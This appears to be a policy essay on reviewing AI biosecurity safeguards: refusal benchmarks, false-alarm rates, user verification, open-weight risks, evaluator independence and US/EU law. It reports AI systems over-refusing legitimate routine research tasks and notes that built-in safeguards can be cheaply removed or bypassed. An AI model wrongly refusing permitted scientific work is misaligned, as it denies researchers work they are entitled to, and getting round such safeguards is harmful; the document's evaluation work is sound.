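Refusals are the easiest safeguard to measure, since anyone who can use a model can send it requests and count how many it answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers using 542 requests written by fifteen specialists. In 249 of the requests, the user sought knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should withhold from all ordinary users. Another 149 concerned dual-use research that models should discuss only with verified scientists. The other 144 were harmless, although some were deliberately close to the boundary.

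The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 requests in the two restricted groups. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, refusing about 34. Most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to the boundary, so the result does not mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

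A high overall refusal rate, such as 95%, can hide a serious gap in one topic. Among the four models that refused most reliably, a single topic accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous requests they answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name.

The best score also depends on the product. A laboratory assistant for verified scientists should refuse the 249 most dangerous requests and answer the 149 about dual-use research, which would give it a score of 63%. A higher score would mean that it was refusing dual-use requests it should answer. Reviewers should therefore report scores for the two groups of requests separately.

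Scores can change even when no new model has been released. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models they had first tested in May.

| Model | Restricted requests refused, May | Restricted requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

As Gemini improved, it went from almost no blocking by Google's filters to almost complete reliance on them. Its answers to harmless questions barely changed, so stronger safeguards do not always make a model less useful. The falls are more worrying for a company that builds on someone else's model, because its product could lose much of its protection within weeks even if its own engineers change nothing. Such a company should repeat a short refusal test regularly after launch.

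BioTIER sends single requests and does not try to get round a refusal. It records whether the model gave a substantive answer, but not whether the answer was correct. Its scores therefore show how a model responds to direct requests, and a company still needs specialists to test how well its safeguards withstand a persistent attacker.

Agents need a different test because they work with files and tools. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which could help in developing an antivenom. Another 46 "red-team" tasks were fictional requests that sounded ordinary but involved a hazard that became clear only when the agent analysed the data.

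Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which hid hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

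Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to wording. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the red-team tasks had avoided obvious warning signs. The comparison was therefore designed to be difficult for filters, and it does not show that they usually block more good requests than bad ones. Wintermute and colleagues also point out that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. A company might reasonably refuse some of them when the user is anonymous.

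Asking the model to judge the biology may help, but the evidence is limited. When the researchers told agents to decide whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from about 13%. But in one combination, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% the filter had already blocked.

### Why most alarms are false

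Dangerous requests make up almost three-quarters of BioTIER and over two-fifths of BioSecBench-Refusal, but they are probably very rare in a real product. If so, a safeguard with the same error rates would have a higher share of false alarms among the requests it flags in the product than in either benchmark.

Suppose a company's users have 10 million conversations about biology, and one in a million is malicious. The company's filter catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. On average, it would catch 9.5 of the 10 malicious conversations, but it would also flag about 100,000 benign ones. A randomly chosen flagged conversation would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of being malicious.

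At five minutes per flag, checking the whole set would take more than 8,000 hours. If these conversations all came from one month, the company would need about 50 full-time reviewers, and each would see a real case roughly twice a year. People who find nothing for months tend to stop looking carefully, so they might miss some of the real cases the filter had caught.

The company could put a slower, more accurate automated check between the filter and the reviewers. If this check passed on 90% of the malicious conversations it received and 2% of the benign ones, the reviewers would have about 2,000 conversations to read, roughly one person's monthly work. The company would also miss about one more malicious conversation.

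Nobody knows how many biology conversations are malicious. Even if the figure were 100 times higher, the filter would still produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. A company should therefore not suspend an account because of a single flag. Blocking one answer automatically is easier to justify, because a wrongly blocked user loses much less than a wrongly suspended one.

Some scientists would face more of these false alarms than others. Suppose 2% of the conversations, or 200,000, are about virology and account for half the false alarms. A quarter of the virology conversations would then be flagged, even though the company's overall false-alarm rate was 1%. The benchmarks suggest that something like this happens. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the gap between refusals of routine and red-team tasks widened as the biosafety level rose from one to three. Companies should therefore measure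 false alarms separately for fields such as virology and toxicology, whose researchers may be best placed to respond to an outbreak.

A company that waits for several flags before acting can still mistake a legitimate researcher for an attacker, because a virologist who triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. To distinguish between them, the company needs to know more about the user.

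### Verifying users

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that companies should rely less on judging outputs and more on judging users. Software cannot yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, and comparing it with known threats will miss designs that don't resemble them. Banks have a similar difficulty with money laundering because a single payment seldom reveals its purpose, so they verify their customers and watch for unusual transactions.

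Feldman and colleagues propose a system in which a university or company vouches for its researchers, and the host of the AI tool decides which institutions to trust. The host then compares what each person does with their stated purpose. A researcher working on influenza vaccines could generate proteins that resemble parts of the virus and continue after a brief review. The same output from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would prompt a closer investigation. A person would make every decision to suspend an account, and institutions that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all their staff.

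Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sorts tools into four risk levels and bases the checks on users on those levels. Anyone may use a tool at the lowest level. At the other three, the rules are looser for people who use a hosted version than for those who want the full model.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
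|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy carriers that avoid existing immunity | Identified, affiliated users with a reason to use the tool | Identified, affiliated users |
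| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | Identified, affiliated users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, affiliated users with a reason to use the tool |

The developer might confirm an institutional email address as a basic check. To establish that someone has a reason to use a tool, it could check their identity document, their publications, and whether they have completed any available training on protecting such tools from misuse. To check a specific project, it might read the grant documents or contact a colleague. DNA suppliers often require more for sensitive orders than even the strictest of these checks. Carter and Butchello assume that the tool only produces a design on a computer, and recommend extra oversight for tools connected to laboratory equipment.

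Cost is the most practical objection. A developer has to pay for hosting, legal agreements and staff to check users, and a university group may lose the people who run the system when their contracts end. American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could do this, but smaller organisations found it hard. Shared platforms could spread the cost, and funders could provide computing to developers who manage access properly.

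Verification can also exclude legitimate scientists. A researcher at a famous university can easily prove an affiliation, but someone at a new institute in a poorer country may have no recognised email address and few publications. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests. Feldman and colleagues would let established institutions sponsor outsiders, which helps people who already have contacts. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, and one of the experts they consulted wanted a person to make the decision rather than an automated check. Carter and Butchello also point out that hosting a model can widen access, since users don't need powerful computers or the skill to run it themselves.

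Insiders are harder to screen out, because a malicious employee of a respected laboratory has a real affiliation and can describe a real project. A government can also set up a research institute as a front. Feldman and colleagues accept both limits and expect verification mainly to deter individuals acting alone and to make misuse traceable. Anthropic's disclosure supports these modest expectations, because checking publications would probably not have kept out the working scientists it describes. Checking identities and locations might have exposed the reseller, but it could not have revealed the ultimate purpose of the scientists' work.

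Restricting a tool also becomes less effective if people can get its abilities elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public information. GPT-5.6 Sol has successfully rebuilt published tools, which suggests that this has begun.

Even so, verification solves a problem that better filters alone cannot. If the hypothetical company moved its virologists to a verified service with a looser filter, it could avoid up to half its false alarms. Any malicious insider among them would also face the looser filter, so the company would have to monitor that service more closely.

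### A separate verdict for each deployment

A company that offers both a public and a verified service has two sets of safeguards around the same model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends judging them separately. This is one of its seven recommendations, and the table shows how they apply to an AI laboratory assistant.

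| GovAI's recommendation | How a company might apply it to a laboratory assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk and with false alarms on benign requests | Give refusal rates by topic and the share of routine questions blocked |
| 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do | Say how much effort outside specialists needed and how useful the answers then were |
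| 3. Report adequacy for each major deployment configuration | Judge the chat service and the version that controls robots separately |
| 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a capability tier | Tighten monitoring when the model starts to save trained biologists substantial time |
| 5. Report how new findings change the assessment | Reassess after a customer discovers a gap |
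| 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable | Let verified virologists use functions that the public cannot |
| 7. Add compensating oversight wherever restrictions are relaxed | Keep records of those virologists' sessions and review a sample |

The third recommendation matters most for a release decision, because an attacker can choose the least protected way to reach the model. Suppose 95% of a model's users reach it through an app whose safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the rest use a programming interface whose safeguards stop 40%. The average across all users is about 92%, but an attacker who chose the programming interface would get most dangerous requests answered. The company should fix or close that interface before release, even if the average is high.

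A filter may work well when a customer types questions into a chat window but fail when an agent passes protein sequences between programs, because those exchanges contain few words for it to check. A developer's refusal scores for its chatbot are therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory assistant built on the same model will behave.

Companies and governments still have no agreed way to decide when safeguards are good enough. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, American officials feared that people could get round its safeguards against cyberattacks, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. The officials had no established process to follow, so they raised their concerns informally.

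GovAI also outlines how evaluators could combine results for all the layers into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against particular kinds of attacker. Such levels would make products easier to compare, but GovAI presents the scheme as preliminary, and most current evaluations cover only the safeguards closest to the model. A combined level could also hide an important weakness, because an excellent filter might raise the level without making up for account controls that let a banned user return the same week. A company that adopts such levels should therefore still publish the result for each layer.

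### When the weights are open

Publishing a model's weights allows the fewest safeguards of any form of deployment. Users run the model on their own computers, where the company cannot filter requests, verify identities or monitor conversations. The published model retains the effects of refusal training and of removing data, but studies have found that people can remove such built-in safeguards at low cost. The company cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

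Reviewers should therefore judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards. They should assess what it can do without refusing, given the tools and extra training a capable user could add, and compare that with the company's capability thresholds. A model acceptable only because of its safeguards may be suitable for a hosted service but not for open release. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as having reached its High threshold and relied on safeguards to make it safe enough to offer. Under this test, that judgment would have ruled out publishing the weights.

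OpenAI carried out a worst-case assessment before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Those models are now more than a year old, so the assessment provides little evidence about current risk, but it set a useful precedent for examining what malicious users could turn an open model into.

In BioTIER, the larger gpt-oss model refused 47.1% of the restricted requests, more than any other open-weight model. Such refusals may stop a casual user and are worth having, but a determined attacker can remove them, so they should not count in favour of open release.

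Open models also affect how much protection a closed model's safeguards provide. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months, and argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if a capable, permissive open model is available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted requests. However, BioTIER did not check whether those answers were correct, and a wrong answer may hold an attacker back. Closed-model safeguards still limit access to capabilities that open models lack, though perhaps only for a few months at a time. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that measures outside AI, such as screening DNA orders, become more important as capabilities spread.

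Scientists need model weights to check published results and adapt models to new problems. Carter and Butchello treat these as legitimate grounds for access and describe ways to provide it without publishing everything. A developer can give the weights to verified researchers under a licence that forbids sharing, or let them use the weights in a protected computing environment that prevents downloads. It can also publish the code and training data without the weights if retraining the model would cost too much for most people, though that barrier will weaken as computing gets cheaper. A licence works only if every recipient keeps to it, so the protected environment is safer for the riskiest tools.

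A company that is unsure whether to release a model's weights can first offer the model through a hosted service. It can then study how people use the model while it can still tighten the filters or withdraw access. A few months without visible trouble would be evidence only about the hosted version with its safeguards, so the company would still have to test the model without those safeguards before publishing the weights.

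## Who should conduct the review, and what the law requires

A company can run every test well and still release a dangerous system if the people judging the results want the launch to go ahead. Outside reviewers have less reason to want that, but they know the system less well and may have only a few days with it. Most companies that need a full review will therefore need more than one kind of reviewer. Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits.

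### The candidates

| Reviewer | Biological expertise | Access to the system | Independence | Speed | Ability to hold secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Usually little, except at biology companies | Complete | Very low | Hours or days | Fair, because many people may see the results |
| Internal specialist team | Good, if the company can recruit | Complete | Depends on who sets its pay and budget | Days or weeks | Good |
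| Committee or board | Varies | Mostly summaries from others | Depends on who appoints it | One meeting, once the evidence is ready | Good |
| Third-party evaluator | High in its own field | Whatever the developer grants | High, unless it relies on one client | Weeks | Depends on its contracts and security |
| Government institute | High in a few countries | Whatever the developer grants, unless the law compels more | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Weeks | Very good, including classified material |

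The product team can do the initial screening, but it should not decide the outcome of a full review, because its members would be judging whether their own work was too dangerous to sell.

An internal specialist team can follow a model through training and retest it the day after a fix, which an outsider can rarely do. But if the head of product sets the team's budget and bonuses, its members will find it hard to recommend a delay. They should report to someone whose targets don't include launching the model.

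A committee decides whether to approve a release by reading the specialists' findings, and seldom runs tests itself. It is useful only if it can refuse a release and can question the specialists without their managers present. At least one member should know enough biology to spot a weak argument.

Third-party evaluators offer expertise that few companies could employ full time, and they have usually tested rival models too. Government institutes can add intelligence that no company has, such as which groups are trying to obtain biological weapons. The journalist Jacob Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) describes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive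 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have sent CAISI models for security testing. The companies did this voluntarily, so CAISI could examine only what they chose to provide.

These outside checks are not fully independent of one another. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, following an earlier contract from CAISI. Developers such as OpenAI also use its tests. SecureBio's wide experience is a good reason to hire it, but if its tests miss a danger, a developer, an outside evaluator and two governments could all miss it. A regulator should commission at least some biological tests from a different group.

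### Builders, checkers and auditors

Large companies often divide this work into what accountants call three lines. The first builds the product and its safeguards, the second checks them, and the third, made up of auditors, evaluates the checking.

For the AI laboratory assistant described in earlier sections, engineers train the filter and connect the ordering function. A specialist team then tries to get hazardous help from the finished product and reports what it finds. An auditor need not repeat all those tests, because rerunning a few chosen at random would show whether the team reported its scores honestly. The auditor also checks whether the team tested the version customers will get, whether anyone left out a failed test, and whether the committee received the specialists' objections in their original wording.

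The auditor's role is easy to confuse with the third-party evaluator's. An evaluator tests the model and can find that it is dangerous, while an auditor reviews the company's checks and can find that nobody checked whether the model was dangerous. A company that hires SecureBio to test a model has strengthened its checks but still lacks an audit, and SecureBio should not audit tests it designed.

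California law includes a similar rule. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm summary on Mondaq, says that auditors there may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Any company could adopt both rules for its internal auditors.

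### What a small firm without biologists can do

A start-up with twenty employees cannot staff three lines, but it can still make sure that the person who built the product is not the only one to judge it. The chief technology officer might screen the product, an outside biosecurity specialist might review it, and a non-executive director might decide whether to approve it. If the firm has no such director, an investor's representative could make that decision, though investors also have an interest in seeing the product launched.

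Finding the specialist is the hard part. University biosafety officers are reasonable people to ask first about accident risks, but many will know little about AI or deliberate misuse, so the start-up may need a second adviser. Commercial testing may also help. In *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, an announcement about its agreement with CAISI's predecessor, the AI company Scale AI promised that AI builders "of any size" could test with it. That is a vendor's claim about models in general, so a firm with a protein-design tool should ask whether the tester has assessed one before.

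Small firms also have to choose what to test. According to UK AISI's summary, its French counterpart, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time and money to start with how relevant a test is to a decision. Suppose a start-up has $15,000 and must choose between a benchmark and five days of a specialist's time. If it will host the model for verified customers whatever the score, the benchmark is a waste. The specialist might find that one feature is much riskier than the rest, and the firm could then leave that feature out.

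A firm with no expertise in biology should not test its product by trying to make it produce hazardous material. Its staff would not recognise a correct answer, and they might create a document they don't know how to protect. If the screening raises a concern and the firm can't find a reviewer, it should keep the feature switched off, which may delay the launch but requires no knowledge of biology.

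### What an outside evaluator should insist on

Hiring outside reviewers adds little if the company can choose what they see and suppress what they find. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that addresses this. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies AEF-1.

SecureBio asks for the model both as customers will get it and without safeguards, and it discloses in its public reports which configurations it had for each evaluation and for how long. If the access was too limited to support a judgement, it has to say so in the report. Readers need this information to compare SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because only the second assessment included a version without safety training.

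SecureBio sometimes asks a developer to cover the cost of the work and sometimes accepts no money, and it discloses which arrangement applies. Payment may not depend on the results, and the developer may not control the choice of methods or the write-up.

The developer sees the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but it cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio withholds biological details that could help an attacker, partly by checking them against the restricted topics in its BioTIER test. It tells readers if these cuts materially affect its conclusions.

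SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being quoted out of context. This also makes it harder for a company to hide unfavourable reports. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A company that hired five and published only the most favourable report would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one that cleared it (1 − 0.9⁵). If each evaluator can publish, readers can see the other four reports too.

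SecureBio also protects its tests from its clients. It gives developers summary scores instead of task-by-task results, which would let them improve the model on those tasks. Developers do not see the answers to its private tests and may not train on any of its evaluations.

AEF-1 binds only the evaluator. A developer can refuse the access that SecureBio requests and, at worst, have the refusal noted in a report. SecureBio's account also describes no outside body that checks whether evaluators comply. A company can partly address these gaps by specifying in the contract the configurations it will supply, the dates, the evaluator's right to publish, and a short deadline for the company's comments.

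The need to keep dangerous details secret is a weaker reason for limiting publication than developers sometimes suggest. UK AISI describes a Canadian government institute's case for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold biological datasets and successful ways to bypass the safeguards. Readers can then judge whether the test was sensible without learning those details.

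### Who pays the reviewer

Even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can influence it. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer cannot easily afford to lose that developer, whatever the terms of its contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is examining. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. But the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, so the fund would help only if outsiders decided who gets the money.

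Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how complicated these ties can become. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will get £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the companies provide the full amount, they will have supplied two-thirds of its funding.

OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of the companies' share is described as cash. The companies set the price of their own credits, so their pledges may cost them much less than the stated amounts. The lab would also build its work around products that its donors could later withdraw.

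The conflict is limited for now, because the lab will start with early detection of biological threats and the development of vaccines and treatments, and the announcement gives it no role in testing models before release. But the lab needs frontier models for its work, and very few companies make them. The arrangement would become much harder to defend if ministers asked the lab whether an OpenAI or Anthropic model was too dangerous to sell. They should leave that question to AISI, which received a further £120 million in the same package (Reid's article prints the pound figures as euros). The lab could also ask its donors to guarantee access to models for a fixed period, whatever it publishes.

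Individual reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and previously advised the British prime minister on AI. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, and few people understand both AI and government. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and disclosing current funding will not reveal that motive. Waiting periods like California's would help.

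### Should companies assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is that a developer's staff know how they trained the model, can test it throughout development and can change it when they find a problem. Self-assessment also means fewer people handle dangerous results. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had about a week with GPT-5.5, and no outside group could examine every update from every company. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise in appropriate cases, which would leave most of the work to the developer.

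Critics object that a company can choose its own test questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which she argued can bias the results and makes it harder to standardise tests (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new audit laws, also said that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

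How a developer grades tests is probably a smaller problem than how it chooses them, sets thresholds and interprets borderline results, because it has much more freedom in those decisions. When OpenAI and SecureBio each ran the Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5.6 Sol, their scores were within two percentage points of each other. Anthropic made a decision of the second kind when it changed its CB-2 definition in May 2026, and rerunning a benchmark could not have shown whether the change was justified.

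A company can reasonably run its own tests, and outsiders should spend their limited time reviewing its choice of tests and its conclusions. For a product far below any threshold, an internal review with occasional outside spot checks is enough. If a company would rely on safeguards to make a dangerous model safe to release, someone outside the company should also assess those safeguards.

### The law in late 2026

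Nearly all the binding rules apply to developers of very large general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must review | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones | EU AI Office; often outside evaluators for companies that sign the Code |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State authorities; no outside audit required |
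| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; audits are optional | Auditors must register and meet independence rules | The state oversees the auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Manage catastrophic risks, publish a framework and make disclosures | Third-party auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | A new state office |
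| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; participation is voluntary | Offer models to the government for early access | National Security Agency and other agencies, for cyber capabilities |

The EU rules come closest to requiring a biological risk review. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Code of Practice explains how to do this and includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those to assess. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that choose another method. A signatory should normally bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is no riskier than one already assessed or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but doesn't settle what counts as appropriate. The Commission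 can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

In October 2026, GovAI published a critique of how this works for biology. Besides the difficulty of comparing providers' results, it found that evaluations concentrate on the ordinary public product and less consistently cover other arrangements that may change the risk, such as managed access for vetted scientists. The AI Office also has little information about how providers monitor new biological findings, pass them to senior staff and respond. GovAI wants providers to evaluate managed access separately, report uplift in a standard format, publish how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and link each capability threshold to a named response. It also wants proper procedures for incidents after release.

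Those requests are sensible, but providers cannot meet several of them until the AI Office issues new guidance. GovAI and SecureBio belong to the consortium that the Commission hired to monitor these risks, so GovAI has an interest in the Commission wanting more biological evaluation. That work also gives GovAI good knowledge of what is missing.

How far the Act applies to specialised models remains unsettled. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it would be desirable for providers of ESM3 and similar models to have the stricter duties.

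California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats expert-level help with biological weapons as a possible cause of catastrophe. A large developer that releases a new model must summarise its assessment of such risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law leaves the choice of reviewer to the company, which can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion.

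SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors in California. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling audits of a company's compliance with Californian AI law. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and can apply for a higher, optional status as an "independent verification organisation". Mondaq reports that an order from Newsom on 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations' staff inside frontier companies. A biologist who advises a start-up on a protein tool is probably not conducting an audit under these laws, because their definition covers only controls needed to comply with state law.

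Illinois went further in July with a law that includes outside audits. Mills reports that the law's disclosure duties begin in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the same time. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and that an office in the state's financial regulator would assess the developers.

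Federal arrangements remain voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence. The provision concerns cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify by their "advanced cyber capabilities". Biology is not a criterion, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test such a model if the developer offers it.

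The government can, however, restrict models through export controls. Mills recounts that, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't quickly exclude only foreigners, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Such controls could presumably also apply to a model with dangerous biological abilities. They could disrupt a review, because an outside evaluator with foreign staff might need a licence to test the model.

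Most companies fall outside these requirements. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about a hundred times the computing used to train ESM3, which is itself very large for a biological AI tool. A start-up with a small protein-design model, or a firm that connects laboratory equipment to another company's chatbot, will usually have no specific legal duty to conduct a biological risk review. The lack of a duty is a gap in the law and poor evidence that the product is safe.

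### The proposals in Washington

The several rival bills before Congress differ mainly over who tests the models and who can stop a release. None had reached a floor vote by 20 September 2026, according to Mills.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own safety framework. Developers could pay the auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation.

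The bill addresses two problems from earlier sections fairly well. A developer could excuse a model's output by showing that the same information was publicly available, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though some might respond by flagging everything, because a verifier that approved an inadequately protected model would lose its licence unless it had flagged the weakness and recommended an adequate fix.

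Its central test is less convincing. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighted by probability and size. Nobody can estimate with any confidence the probability that a model will cause a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan's office, quoted in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), said the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

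Anthropic's draft bill uses a similar definition of catastrophe but makes a release harder to stop. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a near-term danger of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from hasty or political decisions. But evidence of biological risk is seldom clear enough to prove a near-term danger in court, and the harm may be irreversible by the time it is. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it is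 drafting, so it has both useful knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to a model before release so that it could examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA specialises in electronic intelligence, so it would need to borrow or hire biologists. It is good at keeping secrets, but outsiders might learn very little about the reasons for its conclusions.

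In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the strictest of these plans, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. Its summary calls for independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and for a ban on the most dangerous ones. Testing before use is an important difference because a developer's own employees could misuse or mishandle a model months before customers see it, and a review tied to public release would come too late to prevent this.

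All four plans concentrate on catastrophes. Neither an accident that infected two laboratory workers nor a toxin attack that injured 40 people would meet the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. Companies would have to look for such harms on their own initiative.

### Liability and safe harbours

A company that reviews its product creates a record that a court may later read. Suppose a test gives an ambiguous result, the company adds a filter and releases the product, and two years later someone misuses it. A lawyer for the victims will present the test as a warning that the company ignored. A rival that never tested its product has no such record. Some company lawyers may therefore advise against thorough testing, even though the public needs it.

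A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who take specified precautions. Mondaq reports that under a new California law, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm caused by AI, which is a small step towards a safe harbour. Congress could go further, for example by reducing penalties for firms that start biological reviews before any law requires them. Early reviews would give regulators evidence about which tests are useful and help small firms that cannot afford a long dispute over whether they were careful enough.

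Full immunity could lead companies to buy the cheapest review that qualifies. It would also leave victims uncompensated and weaken one of the few financial reasons a developer has to prevent harm to outsiders. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The company would have to finish the review before release, use a qualified reviewer with the right to publish, give the regulator the full results, and take whatever precautions it had promised for that result. A court could then treat the review as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could still challenge. The rule would protect a company that made an honest mistake about ambiguous results, but not one that launched despite a clear warning.

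## Making and recording the release decision

Once the reviewers have reported, someone with the authority to stop the launch has to decide whether to release the system, release it with conditions, release it only to vetted users, delay it, or withhold it.

### The five options

Unconditional release is appropriate for a system that would stay below the company's capability thresholds even if every safeguard failed. If a system is acceptable only because of its safeguards, the company must keep them in place as a condition of release, and the decision should list each one.

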